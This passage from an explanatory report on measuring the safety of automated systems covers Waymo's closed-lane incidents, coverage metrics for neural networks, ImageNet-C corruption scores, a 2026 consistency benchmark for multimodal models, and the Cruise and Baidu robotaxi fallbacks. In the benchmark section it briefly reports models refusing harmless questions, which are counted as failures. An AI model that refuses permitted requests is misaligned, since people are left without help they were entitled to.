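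A hazard like this can also go unnoticed in an average for a long time. Suppose cars enter a closed lane once per million freeway miles, and one entry in 100 seriously injures a worker. The fleet would drive 100 million freeway miles, on average, before the first such injury. These injuries would add 0.01 serious crashes per million miles, roughly doubling Waymo's current rate but still leaving it at about a tenth of the human rate on city streets.

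Waymo's own figures suggest that a crash rate gives little warning of hazards. Its data to December 2025 imply three serious crashes. Over the next six months, its cars drove about 92 million more miles in the same four cities with no further serious crashes recorded, although the count relies on police reports and could still rise. All the closed-lane incidents of the spring happened during those six months. Crash counts also leave out cars that stop safely but block the road, as many Waymos did in the San Francisco blackout of December 2025.

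The incidents came in groups, which weakens the defence that they were "largely isolated". Eight happened on one day in April, seven on one day in May, and three on each of two days in November. Cars running the same software can all misread the same closure, which makes the closure a shared cause of many failures. The DMV also knew that the first fix had not been enough, which matters more than the number of incidents.

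A ban that covers only freeways seems a proportionate response to a fault that came back after a repair, at least until somebody compares how often humans and Waymos enter the closures they encounter. None of the figures that Waymo or the DMV gave include that comparison, so they don't settle whether the ban will prevent injuries. There is a reasonable case against it. People who would have taken a Waymo on the freeway may now drive themselves, and human drivers enter closed lanes too, so the ban could lead to more injuries if Waymo's cars are safer overall on freeways.

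Waymo says that its crash record shows a benefit compared with human drivers, but that it uses a safety case to decide whether a new version is safe enough.

### Estimating the surprises still to come

School buses and roadworks are familiar hazards that any developer would list, but Waymo was surprised by how its cars behaved around them in particular circumstances. A log of such surprises can help estimate how many are still to come.

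Suppose a developer has logged 1,000 surprises and sorted them into kinds, and 200 of them are the only one of their kind. The Good–Turing estimate, which grew out of Alan Turing's wartime codebreaking and which his colleague I. J. Good published in 1953, is:

chance that the next surprise is of a new kind ≈ kinds seen once ÷ surprises logged = 200 ÷ 1,000 = 20%

The reason is clearer if a reader shuffles the log's 1,000 entries and goes through them in order. The last entry is equally likely to be any of them, and its kind will be new to the reader only if it appears nowhere else in the log. That is true of 200 entries, so the chance is 20%. The next surprise should be much like that last entry, so the chance that it is of a new kind is also about 20%.

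Waymo's fleet drove about half a million miles a day in early 2026. If a fleet of that size had one surprise every 10,000 miles, it would have 50 a day, and the result implies that about 10 of them would be of a kind nobody had logged before.

Comparing two hazard lists gives an estimate of how many hazards exist, while Good–Turing estimates how likely the next event is to be of a new kind. Neither measures risk, because the unseen 20% might all be harmless or might include a hazard that kills people.

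The estimate assumes that surprises are independent, that the mix of surprises stays the same and that the log is complete and consistently sorted. Waymo's incidents show how each assumption can fail:

- Seven cars that enter the same closure produce seven entries. The kind then looks familiar, although the fleet has met it on only one occasion, so the estimate comes out too low.
- A car that drives confidently into a closed lane may not register anything unusual, so the developer has to learn of it from somebody else.
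- An analyst who files ramp signs, cones and police traffic breaks together under "road closures" will have fewer kinds that appear only once. If broad categories like this cut the 200 to 20, the estimate falls to 2% with no change to the cars.

New cities bring a different mix of unexpected hazards. Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, says Waymo operates in 15 American cities, while the crash comparison covers five. Waymo acknowledges that its data include no appreciable snowfall. A driving log from Phoenix may be a good guide to safety there next month, but a poor one to the first winter in a snowy city.

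A software update can remove a known fault, fail to remove it or create another, so miles driven with the old version are only indirect evidence about the new one. This problem also affects the rule of three. If Waymo counted just one month of driving at its early-2026 pace, about 15 million miles, even a month with no serious crashes would give an upper bound of 0.20 serious crashes per million miles, barely below the human rate of 0.21.

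Waymo combines data from all versions of its system, and it points out that researchers do the same when they study automatic braking. The combined data are reasonable for measuring the fleet's overall effect, especially as recent miles make up much of the total, but they are much weaker evidence about a manoeuvre that an update has just changed.

### Covering situations instead of miles

A developer can also list in advance what a vehicle might meet and test it all. A scenario is a sequence of events, such as a lorry braking while the car behind it changes lanes. A situation is a combination of conditions at one moment. Scenario coverage and situation coverage are the shares of the listed scenarios or situations that the developer has tested. This avoids an important weakness of counting miles, which is that another million miles on a quiet road adds very little new information.

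The 2025 study *Probabilistic Safety Verification for an Autonomous Ground Vehicle* shows how this works for a robot vehicle that patrols a warehouse:

1. Domain and safety experts describe the conditions in which the vehicle will operate, then choose which factors to include and in how much detail. Here there are four, each with a yes-or-no answer. Is the vehicle passing through a door? Is there an obstacle in its path? Is a person present? Is another robot present?
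2. Combining the answers gives 2⁴ = 16 situations, which form the grid.
3. Tests show how often each situation leads to each of the others, or to a failure such as a collision. With nothing nearby, for instance, the vehicle has a 5% chance of meeting another robot at the next step and a 1% chance of failing.
4. A program called a probabilistic model checker uses these figures to calculate the chance of a failure within the next few steps from each starting situation.

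The modelled risk ranges from 11% when an obstacle, a person and another robot are all present to 44% when only another robot is present. That ordering is hard to believe for a real warehouse, so the numbers are probably only meant to illustrate the method.

Full coverage of this grid would mean that the vehicle had met every combination of the four answers at least once. The vehicle could do that without ever meeting a wet floor, a dark aisle or a person running, because the grid doesn't include them. "Person present" is a single answer whether that person is standing still, carrying a ladder or signalling the vehicle to stop.

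The grid can also shrink, because the researchers' method drops situations that never came up in testing. They assume there are four of these. Coverage is then 75% (12 of 16) if the dropped situations still count, and 100% if they don't. In all four, the vehicle passes through a door with an obstacle in its way, and in one of them a person and another robot are also present. The researchers acknowledge that leaving out rare situations could mean leaving out dangerous ones.

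Adding detail to a grid makes it more useful but soon makes it too large to test in full. Ten factors with five values each give almost 10 million situations. Testing every pair of values is much easier, because there are only 1,125 pairs and one test covers 45 of them. But testing only pairs can miss a failure that needs three conditions at once, such as a closed lane at night with no cones across it.

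A grid for freeway driving would surely include closed lanes. The developer could count that cell as covered after testing a lane blocked by a row of cones, and the car could still miss a closure marked only by a sign on the ramp, as one did in Phoenix. Waymo's incidents are a good reason to split that cell into several and to measure the share of encountered closures that the cars handle correctly. But the developer learns where to split it only after a failure or from somebody who knows how road crews work.

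Some of the same researchers have since tried to deal with conditions outside the original design. *Formally Guaranteed Control Adaptation for ODD-Resilient Autonomous Systems* (Vázquez, Imrie and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller that updates its probabilities as it runs and avoids situations that have become too dangerous. The researchers tested it on a simulated ship in 20 variants where a fixed controller always broke a safety requirement. The new controller met the requirements in 14 of them.

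But those requirements were extremely weak. One allowed up to a 95% chance of a near collision over the next 50 situations. The researchers also simulated unexpected conditions by randomly changing the probabilities of moving between situations already in the grid. The grid described other ships by type, number and time to collision, so the controller would have no way to represent a drifting fishing net, even if the ship hit one repeatedly.

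## Image classifiers: do laboratory scores predict real failures?

Counts of miles or situations measure how much of the world a vehicle has encountered. In 2017, researchers proposed measuring how much of a neural network its tests activate. Two years later, others proposed a standard score for how well an image classifier performs on images affected by blur, noise and bad weather. Developers can compute both measures before anyone relies on the system. Other researchers later tested whether these scores predict anything else.

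### Neuron coverage

Programmers often measure how much of a program's code their tests run. That doesn't work for a neural network, because what it has learned is in its weights, not its code. Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *DeepXplore*, found that ten random inputs ran 100% of the code of all 15 networks they checked. They proposed this measure instead:

neuron coverage = units activated by at least one test input ÷ all units in the network

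A unit counts as activated if its output exceeds a threshold the tester chooses. Suppose a network has four units and the test set is two photographs.

| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output for photograph A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Output for photograph B | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Highest output | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

With a threshold of 0.5, only units 1 and 2 count as covered, so coverage is 50%. The same two photographs give 100% with a threshold of 0, 75% with 0.2 and 25% with 0.75. Real networks are as sensitive to the threshold. In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) measured eight networks on unaltered test images. Average coverage was 86% with a threshold of 0 and 1% with 0.75.

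DeepXplore is also the name of a tool that uses coverage to look for faults:

1. It takes an input that several networks, all trained for the same task, classify in the same way.
2. It alters the input, for example by darkening a photograph, so as to make one network disagree with the others and to activate a unit that no test has activated yet.
3. When the networks disagree, at least one of them must be wrong, so it saves the altered input as a test.

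The tool found thousands of errors. One driving network correctly turned left at a bend but turned right into the guardrail when the image was slightly darker.

### Did higher coverage find more faults?

Pei and colleagues ran their tool on handwritten digits with and without the instruction to increase coverage by activating new units. In all three pairs of runs, the tool found fewer disagreements with the instruction than without it (776 instead of 871, 680 instead of 789, and 658 instead of 734).

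They respond that a raw count of failures is misleading, because tiny changes to one failing image can produce any number of failures with the same cause. They wanted coverage to make the tests more varied, and the altered images did differ 7% to 30% more from the originals. They are right about counting, but their measure of variety is weak because it adds up pixel changes, and an image can change a lot while still exposing the same fault.

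In a much larger test, Harel-Canada and colleagues altered sets of 100 images with two standard attack algorithms, which look for small changes that make a network err. They added a reward for activating more units and varied its strength. This produced 2,095 test sets for networks that read digits, recognise objects or steer a car. They then calculated 64 correlations between coverage and each of three qualities that a test set should have, counting a correlation of 0.7 or more as strong.

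| Quality of the test set | Strong positive correlations | Negative correlations |
|---|---|---|
| Finds more errors | 2 of 64 | 33 of 64 |
| Contains more natural images | 1 of 64 | 44 of 64 |
| Produces a more even mix of answers | 3 of 64 | 21 of 64 |

Both strong correlations with errors came from one digit-reading network under one attack. Lowering the threshold from 0.2 to 0 changed the correlation for that network from 0.76 to −0.67.

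As the reward for coverage grew, the average share of images that fooled the network fell from 65% to 35%. Part of that fall comes from the study's design, since an algorithm that has to raise coverage has less freedom to search for errors. The study is therefore strong evidence against generating tests to raise coverage, but weaker evidence about the coverage of tests chosen for other reasons. Harel-Canada and colleagues don't call the measure useless.

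Harel-Canada and colleagues also found an easy way to inflate coverage. In one digit-reading network, images of the number 8 activate more units than other digits do. The algorithm raised coverage by about 40%, largely by making digits look like eights to the network, which then gave "8" as 45% of its answers. The researchers also examined images made by DeepXplore and a similar tool, and found many driving scenes that were completely white but still labelled with a "correct" steering angle.

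In *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality*, Yan, Tao and colleagues (2020) asked whether retraining a network on higher-coverage tests improves it. Across eight networks and three image datasets, they found no consistent relationship between coverage and accuracy under attack. Networks retrained on coverage-guided images resisted coverage-guided alterations but not standard attacks, while networks trained against a standard attack remained vulnerable to coverage-guided alterations.

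*Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) suggests that coverage seemed to find faults because the search was designed to find errors, and that the search would probably have found them anyway.

A deeper problem is that neuron coverage counts each unit separately, as if it were a line of code, and ignores combinations of units. Four units have 16 combinations of on and off, but a single photograph that activates all four gives 100% coverage after testing only one combination. Harel-Canada and colleagues give the example of one unit that detects vehicles and another that detects stop signs. A photograph containing both covers both units, even if nobody has tested a stop sign on an empty road. Unlike mutation coverage, neuron coverage also doesn't check whether a test would notice a fault.

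### Finer ways to count

Researchers have proposed many refinements. Some divide each unit's range of outputs into sections and count how many the tests reach, while others count outputs outside the range seen in training. Surprise coverage compares a test's activations with those of the training data. In *Importance-Driven Deep Learning System Testing*, Gerasimou, Eniser and colleagues (2020) use the importance of a network's components to judge how varied a test set is. They report that this helps engineers build more robust systems. But Yan and colleagues found that most of the criteria they compared correlate with one another, so switching between those may add little information.

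Neural Coverage, a newer criterion published in 2023, doesn't use thresholds. It measures how much the units' outputs vary, individually and together. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, show that this score can fall when a tester adds tests. If two tests give a unit outputs of +10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding two tests that give +5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5.

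The criterion's designers deal with this by updating the score only when it rises, so the result depends on the order of the tests. The final score is 62.5 if +5 and −5 come first and 100 if they come last. In experiments on real networks, the order changed the score by up to 10.42%. Neural Coverage also has no maximum, so a developer can't use it to tell when to stop testing. Kim and colleagues still think it can guide a program that generates tests, which is a reasonable use because such a guide doesn't have to be a valid measure of safety.

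### The corruption score of ImageNet-C

ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs that researchers use to train and compare image classifiers. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, made a damaged version of it called ImageNet-C. They applied 15 types of corruption, including camera noise, motion blur, snow, fog and heavy file compression, each at five levels of severity.

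Some corruptions are harder than others at the same nominal severity. Fog, for example, often hides an object more than a change in brightness does. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore divide a classifier's errors by those of AlexNet, an older network. If *E*(*s*, *c*) is the percentage of images that a classifier gets wrong at severity *s* of corruption *c*, then:

corruption error for *c* = sum of *E*(*s*, *c*) over the five severities ÷ the same sum for AlexNet

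The mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average of the 15 results, expressed as a percentage. AlexNet scores 100% by definition, and lower is better. ResNet-50, a widely used later network, scored 76.7%, which means that its error rate averaged 76.7% of AlexNet's, not that it got 76.7% of the images wrong.

Suppose a classifier's error rates in fog are 30, 35, 45, 60 and 75%, which add up to 245, while AlexNet's are 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90%, which add up to 350. The corruption error for fog is 245 ÷ 350, or 70%.

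That improvement may only reflect better accuracy on clean photographs. Hendrycks and Dietterich also calculate a relative score, which first subtracts the error rate on clean photographs from the error rate at each severity. If the clean error rate is 24% for the new classifier and 44% for AlexNet, the sums fall to 125 and 130, and the relative corruption error is 96%. The new classifier loses almost as much accuracy in fog as AlexNet does. In real results, mCE also improved a lot from AlexNet to the ResNet family, but the relative score hardly improved.

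Hendrycks and Dietterich define corruption robustness as average accuracy over the corruptions a system will meet, weighted by how often each occurs, but their mean corruption error (mCE) weights every type equally. A classifier would therefore get the same score whether it was used on a robot in a foggy harbour or one in a dim warehouse, although the two robots face very different conditions.

### Does the score carry over to ordinary photographs?

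Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, tested whether classifiers' robustness to artificial changes in images predicts their robustness to natural ones. They ran 204 classifiers in 213 conditions. The artificial conditions included ImageNet-C's corruptions and deliberate attacks. The natural ones used unmodified images, such as neighbouring frames of a video or new photographs of the same kinds of object. For one natural set, ImageNetV2, researchers collected new photographs by repeating the method used for the original ImageNet test set. People do about equally well on the old and new photographs, but all 78 standard classifiers did worse on the new ones.

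A classifier that is more accurate on the original test is usually more accurate on the new one too. To separate robustness from general accuracy, Taori and colleagues fitted a trend to the standard classifiers and measured how far each classifier was above or below it:

effective robustness = accuracy on the new test − accuracy that the trend predicts from the original test

Suppose a classifier scores 80% on the original photographs and 75% on the new ones. If the trend predicts 70% on the new photographs, the classifier's effective robustness is 5 percentage points. A second classifier scores 90% and 76%, but the trend predicts 82% on the new photographs, so its effective robustness is −6 points even though it is more accurate than the first on both tests.

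Among classifiers with special training or extra data, effective robustness to corruption had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2, so it accounted for about 6% of the variation. For deliberate attacks, the correlation was −0.05, which is close to zero. The standard classifiers' ordinary accuracy predicted their accuracy on ImageNetV2 almost perfectly.

A classifier with a good mCE will probably still do well on new photographs, because mCE also rewards general accuracy. The weak correlation concerns robustness beyond that accuracy, which is what a corruption score is supposed to measure.

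Some evidence favours artificial tests. Taori and colleagues found that certain corruptions, such as blur and brightness changes, predicted natural robustness better than the overall average did. Training on artificially distorted images also helped classifiers recognise paintings and sculptures of familiar objects, and one scored 11.2 points above the trend. But classifiers trained on blur or brightness changes gained little on new sets of photographs. Training against attacks made classifiers more stable between video frames than the trend predicted, but they were often less accurate on those frames than ordinary classifiers. Only larger and more varied training data helped with several kinds of natural change, and the gains were small.

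None of the natural tests records accidents, so the study can't show how well either kind of score predicts harm. For a machine that has to work in fog, a test with simulated fog is still more relevant than one with new photographs taken on clear days. But an average over 15 artificial corruptions is not a general measure of robustness.

### Two systems with the same average

Averaging over severities can also hide the shape of a degradation curve. Suppose two classifiers have these accuracies as fog thickens.

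| Severity | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual system | 90% | 85% | 80% | 75% | 70% | 80% |
| Cliff system | 95% | 95% | 95% | 95% | 20% | 80% |

The two classifiers have identical corruption errors for fog because the formula uses only the sum. A worst-case measure gives 70% for one and 20% for the other. Hendrycks and Dietterich distinguish average performance on common corruptions from worst-case performance against changes tailored to fool a particular classifier. The average is suitable for weather, which isn't chosen to exploit a system's weak point, while the worst case is suitable when an attacker can choose the conditions or when one minute of poor performance can kill somebody.

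A sudden rise in errors is worse when nothing warns of it. When a car enters thick fog at speed, its classifier's error rate may jump from 5% to 80%, and the classifier may report each wrong answer with full confidence. Common safeguards can also stop working at that point. A majority vote over three photographs with independent errors cuts a 5% error rate to 0.7%, but raises an 80% error rate to 90%. For the gradual system, the same vote cuts the worst error rate from 30% to 22%. Fog can also cause the sudden rise in every car in the area at the same time.

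The cliff is tolerable when a separate sensor can detect the dangerous conditions and the system has a safe fallback. Suppose all five severities are equally common, and a visibility sensor detects severity 5 90% of the time and makes the machine stop safely. The share of scenes in which the machine acts on a wrong answer falls from 20% to 14.6% for the gradual system and to 5.6% for the cliff system. However, both machines stop in 18% of scenes.

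The cliff system is then a much better choice because it performs well up to an obvious limit, and the operator can exclude thick fog from the system's operational design domain. The gradual system has no obvious limit, so somebody has to decide whether being wrong one time in five at severity 3 is already too often.

The frequency of each severity also matters. If severity 5 made up only 1% of scenes, the cliff system would be wrong in less than 6% of all scenes even without a sensor, but about one in seven of those errors would occur in that 1%. The average alone isn't enough to choose between these two systems, so a developer should publish the whole curve, the expected frequency of each severity and the share of failures that the system detects.

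### Current models: right once or right every time?

The best AI models of 2026 can label images and answer questions about them, and they are far more capable than the classifiers in these older studies. They can still fail when a simple question is changed slightly or repeated. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured both problems in 18 models.

The test has 544 easy questions, more than half of them about images. In one, the model must count the mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four, each with an original and three close variants that change the names, the order of the clauses or the layout of the picture. Each model answered every question six times.

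Kelly and colleagues use those six answers to estimate several scores. If a model gets five of the six right, its single-try accuracy is 83%. The chance that four answers picked at random from the six are all right is 5 in 15, or 33%, and the chance that at least one of the four is right is 100%. For a whole family, they multiply the all-right scores of its four questions, which estimates the chance that the model gets 16 answers right in a row.

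| Model | Right on a single try | Right at least once in 16 | Right all 16 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 100% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 100% | 85.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 100% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 99.3% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 98.8% | 18.6% |

Models inevitably score lower when judged on 16 answers instead of one, and requiring 32 would lower the scores further. The stricter score ranks the models in almost the same order as single-try accuracy, so it adds little for a buyer who only wants the best model. It is much more useful for deciding whether any model is reliable enough to run unattended.

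GPT-6.2 Astra's errors are concentrated in a few questions, which it gets wrong almost every time. If it had an independent 2.2% chance of error on every answer, it would get all 16 right only 70% of the time, compared with its actual 92.4%. Repeatable failures are easier for a developer to find and fix than random ones. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model always got wrong, and half from questions that it sometimes got right.

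Small changes can cause a sharp drop in accuracy. When one of the top 12 models failed in a family of four questions, it usually had trouble with only one and answered the other three correctly every time. The models also tended to fail on the same question. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. A developer who uses a second company's model to check the first may therefore get less protection than expected, because a single awkward image can cause both to fail.

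About 73% of wrong answers came from errors in perception, especially in judging positions and counting objects. Longer reasoning did little to reduce these errors. When Gemini 4 Carbon reasoned for longer, its all-16 score on mathematical and rule-following questions rose from 55.1% to 97.5%, but its score on visual questions rose only from 66.8% to 69.9%.

As with the cliff system, it matters whether anyone can tell that an answer is wrong. Kelly and colleagues count refusals as failures, which makes sense for harmless questions, but refusals are at least easy to detect. Only 3% of failures were refusals, while 95% were wrong answers. Anthropic's models expressed doubt or offered alternatives in 39% of the wrong answers examined, compared with 14% for Google's and 7% for OpenAI's. The researchers didn't check how often the models hedge when they are right, so nobody can tell from these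 figures whether hedging is a reliable warning.

The scores don't measure how often models fail in everyday use, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one of a small panel of mostly older models had got wrong. Taori and colleagues showed how this kind of selection can distort a comparison. On a set of photographs that a ResNet-50 had misclassified, weaker classifiers scored close to chance, while stronger ones gained at least eight points for every point of improvement on ordinary photographs. Kelly and colleagues reduce the problem by testing mainly models released after they had written the questions.

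There is no human score for consistency either, because nobody asked people the same question repeatedly or showed them the variants. People got 90.8% of the original questions right on one try, and 12 of the models scored higher, also on one try.

Consistency matters more for agents, because one mistake can spoil a long task. If each of 20 steps succeeds independently 97.8% of the time, the whole task succeeds only 64% of the time, unless the agent notices and corrects its errors. Stephan Rabanser and others found in a 2026 study, cited by Kelly and colleagues, that agents' accuracy has improved faster than their consistency between runs or their robustness to small changes. A rising average score can therefore overstate how much more dependable agents have become.

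## Cruise and Baidu robotaxis: when the fallback causes harm

A classifier whose accuracy collapses in thick fog can still be safe to use if the machine notices the fog and has a safe fallback. A driverless car's fallback usually ends in a stop. In October 2023, a robotaxi run by Cruise, then part of General Motors, hit a pedestrian in San Francisco, stopped, and then harmed her by pulling over with her trapped underneath. In March 2026, about 100 robotaxis run by the Chinese technology company Baidu created a hazard in Wuhan when they stopped in traffic and stayed there. A count of completed fallbacks could record all of these as successes.

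### From a fault to a standstill

An automated vehicle typically degrades in four steps:

1. A monitor detects a fault, such as a blocked camera, or notices that conditions are outside the operational design domain.
2. The vehicle switches to a reduced mode, for example by slowing down or no longer changing lanes.
3. If it still can't continue safely, it carries out a fallback manoeuvre, such as braking in its lane or pulling over.
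4. It comes to rest in a minimal risk condition, the stable, stopped state that the manoeuvre aims for.

Some designs bring in a human between the second and third steps. Aniculaesei, Aslam and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Safety of Autonomous Vehicles*, describe an onboard monitor that checks whether a safety zone around the vehicle is free of obstacles. When the vehicle needs help, an operator in a remote control centre can take over. In their motorway example, a stationary car partly blocks the lane, so the operator slows the automated vehicle as it passes and then hands control back. They tried the method with parcel deliveries, in a laboratory and on a test track. The design relies on a fast network with little delay, and the operator cannot help a vehicle that loses its connection.

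The best-known definition of a minimal risk condition is in J3016, SAE International's standard for levels of driving automation. It defines the term as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. At level 3, a human must take over when the system prompts them. At level 4, the system must reach a minimal risk condition by itself. The notes allow a stop in the current lane as well as a move out of traffic, and the standard sets no limit on how much risk may remain.

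In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith says he has pushed for four years to add to this definition a minimum standard that a stopped state must meet before it counts. He argues that a car is properly level 4 if it keeps moving safely or reaches a minimal risk condition while it waits for remote assistance, but arguably only level 3 if it simply pauses in an active lane "in a way that a human driver would not". Without a minimum standard, a developer could claim a perfect completion rate for any car that can brake to a stop.

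A minimum standard can't require every car to leave the road, because a car with broken steering may only be able to stop in its lane. Smith's comparison with a human driver allows for this, since human-driven cars also break down in traffic.

### San Francisco, 2 October 2023

Cruise commissioned an external investigation of its crash and a technical analysis of the causes. Philip Koopman, a specialist in the safety of self-driving cars, used the published versions of both to reconstruct the events in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024). The main steps were as follows:

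1. A human-driven car in the next lane hit a pedestrian and threw her into the robotaxi's path.
2. The robotaxi's software lost track of her. The car hit her and stopped.
3. The software classified the collision as an impact to the side of the car, according to the recall report that Cruise later filed with NHTSA.
4. On that basis, the car tried to pull over out of traffic to reach a minimal risk condition.
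5. It dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) before it stopped again.

She survived with severe injuries. Koopman's shorter account, *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024), adds that the car had several possible ways to avoid hitting her. The car also failed to detect that it was dragging her, even though one of its cameras had her legs partly in view.

The pull-over worked as designed and was a reasonable response to the collision the software had registered, but the software had misclassified the collision. A log of fallbacks could therefore show a detected collision, a suitable manoeuvre and a stationary car without revealing the error. A proof that is correct for the wrong world model has the same weakness. This weakness is most likely to matter just after a crash, when a car's information about its surroundings may be at its worst.

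Finding the error required evidence from outside the fallback software. The contractors who provided remote assistance seem to have known about the dragging almost immediately, but Cruise's crisis team had to work it out early the next morning. Cruise then did not volunteer this information to regulators. If a company's staff don't pass on what they saw, its count of harmful fallbacks will be too low, and a regulator who receives only the count cannot correct it.

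Koopman points out that the car would not have dragged her if it had waited for a remote worker to confirm that it could move. Cruise adopted a similar remedy in November 2023, when it recalled 950 cars to change their software so that they would stay still after a collision like this one. The crash shows that a developer needs to count the harm that pulling over causes as well as the harm it prevents, though one crash isn't enough to show that pulling over is usually more dangerous than staying put.

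### Wuhan, 31 March 2026

Baidu's robotaxi service, Apollo Go, had its largest fully driverless operation in Wuhan. At 8:57 p.m. on 31 March, police began receiving reports that its cars were blocking roads, according to Caixin's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). TechNode's *Apollo Go robotaxi glitch in China’s Wuhan triggers major traffic delays* (2026) describes some cars stopped in fast lanes or in the middle of elevated roads with their hazard lights flashing. Reuters (2026) reported that a traffic officer put the number of affected cars at 100 or more.

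Some passengers got help much faster than others. One told a newspaper that the car hesitated at the start, turned a corner and stopped. The screen showed a message that staff would arrive in about five minutes. After ten minutes, the passenger pressed the SOS button, reached an agent within seconds, opened the door and left. Another pressed the emergency button repeatedly and was cut off each time, then called customer service more than 20 times before anyone answered, according to 凤凰网's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026). A third spent nearly two hours on an elevated road before police arrived, according to a commentary published 100 days later, 数智研究社's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026).

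The doors did open, but the traffic officer said some people hesitated to get out. Their hesitation seems sensible on an elevated road at night, where leaving the car may be more dangerous than staying in it. According to Internet Info Agency (2026), the app still showed trips as running normally, so it gave no sign that anyone needed help.

Police said that nobody was injured and that all the passengers got out safely. Online videos showed that other vehicles had rear-ended some of the robotaxis, according to Wang (2026) in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*. Both accounts can be true, because such a collision may damage two cars without hurting anyone. But a record that counted only injuries would show nothing for that night, even though about 100 cars had been in a hazardous state.

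The Wuhan police's preliminary finding was a "system failure", and they gave no more specific cause. Customer service staff blamed network abnormalities, according to EVMagz, and experts quoted in the press suspected a broken communication link. In a commentary, 数智研究社 states as fact that the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud servers and stopped on the spot as a result, but it doesn't name a source. This explanation is plausible and fits what passengers were told, but Baidu has not confirmed it.

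Baidu suspended its service across Wuhan on 1 April. San Vicente's *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis après les incidents* (2026) reported in July that China had resumed issuing robotaxi permits after a pause of several months. By 3 August, people could again order a car in three of Wuhan's outer districts, where the roads are simpler, though some users in one of them, Caidian, waited a long time without getting one. As of early September, Baidu had not published the cause of the failure or what it had changed, according to 金融科技日报's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026). Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the cars would now behave differently after the same fault, or whether Baidu has only made the fault less likely.

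### China's rule on lost communications

China had been preparing its first mandatory safety standard for level 3 and level 4 systems since 2025. Officials finished the final draft on 16 June 2026, eleven weeks after the Wuhan stoppage, and issued the standard as GB 44721-2026 on 30 July. It takes effect on 1 July 2027. Models already approved would have until August 2028 to comply, according to a summary of the draft by Internet Info Agency (2026).

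Under the draft, a system could use remote assistance but must not depend on it to drive. 王 (2026) explains in *趴窝60天后，武汉人呼唤萝卜快跑* that if communications become unstable or the remote helpers can't be reached, the car must handle the situation with its own equipment, for example by stopping safely. This rule alone might not have changed much in Wuhan. If the reported cause is right, the cars did respond without outside help when they lost their connection, by stopping where they were.

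The requirement about where to stop could make more difference. Sun Hang, who helped draft the standard, told the state news agency Xinhua that a level 3 car's fallback should aim to stop safely at the roadside without obstructing traffic. He said a level 4 car should meet a higher requirement and aim to stop in a safe area where it doesn't obstruct traffic (唐, 2026, *自动驾驶有了安全准入基线 从这些方面读懂新国标*). This is close to the minimum that Smith wants, although the car only has to aim for such a stop, not guarantee it.

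A minimum standard of this kind also gives developers a new reason to make cars move in doubtful cases if regulators judge a fallback by whether the car got out of the lane. The Cruise car was trying to get out of the lane when it dragged a pedestrian.

### The case for stopping first

Stopping is a sensible default because a car can brake in a straight line without a map, a network connection or a prediction of what other drivers will do. To pull over, it has to detect what is beside and underneath it, and the fault that triggered the fallback may have damaged its ability to do so. A stopped car also can't drive into anybody. Even a slow manoeuvre can cause severe injuries, as it did in San Francisco, where the car reached only about 7 miles per hour.

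A stop is also much easier to test and prove safe than a manoeuvre across two lanes of traffic. Drivers are supposed to leave enough distance to avoid a car that stops in front of them. An industry insider quoted after the Wuhan stoppage suggested that the cars had probably triggered a safety self-check and that stopping was meant to protect people.

The argument for stopping in the lane is strong when a car's sensors may be unreliable, or when it has just hit something it can't identify. The argument is much weaker for a lost connection, which doesn't disable the cameras or steering. A car that could drive itself a minute earlier should usually be able to reach the side of the road, unless its driving software depended on the cloud servers, in which case that dependence is the fault to fix.

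The defence also considers only one car at a time. 김 (2026), in *우한 로보택시 집단 정지 사태…자율주행 산업의 위기인가, 다음 단계의 시작인가*, cites the Chinese technology outlet 36Kr's argument that a safe stop can be right for an individual car while dozens of simultaneous stops create a new hazard for the city. A hundred stopped cars can block lanes that one would leave open, hold up ambulances and overload the people who are supposed to help the cars.

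### What a degradation measure has to record

A simple calculation can show when a car should move and when it should stay. Let *m* be the chance that the fallback manoeuvre itself causes a collision, *h* the chance per minute that another vehicle hits the car where it has stopped, and *t* the number of minutes until somebody moves it. As long as the risks are small:

risk of one fallback ≈ *m* + *h* × *t*

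Suppose *h* is 1 in 1,000 in the fast lane of an elevated road at night and 1 in 100,000 at a quiet kerb, and help takes 30 minutes. The risk while waiting is about 3% in the fast lane and 0.03% at the kerb, so pulling over is safer if the manoeuvre has less than about a 3% chance of causing a collision. If help takes two hours, the risk of staying in the fast lane rises to about 11%, and pulling over is safer as long as the chance of a collision is below about 11%.

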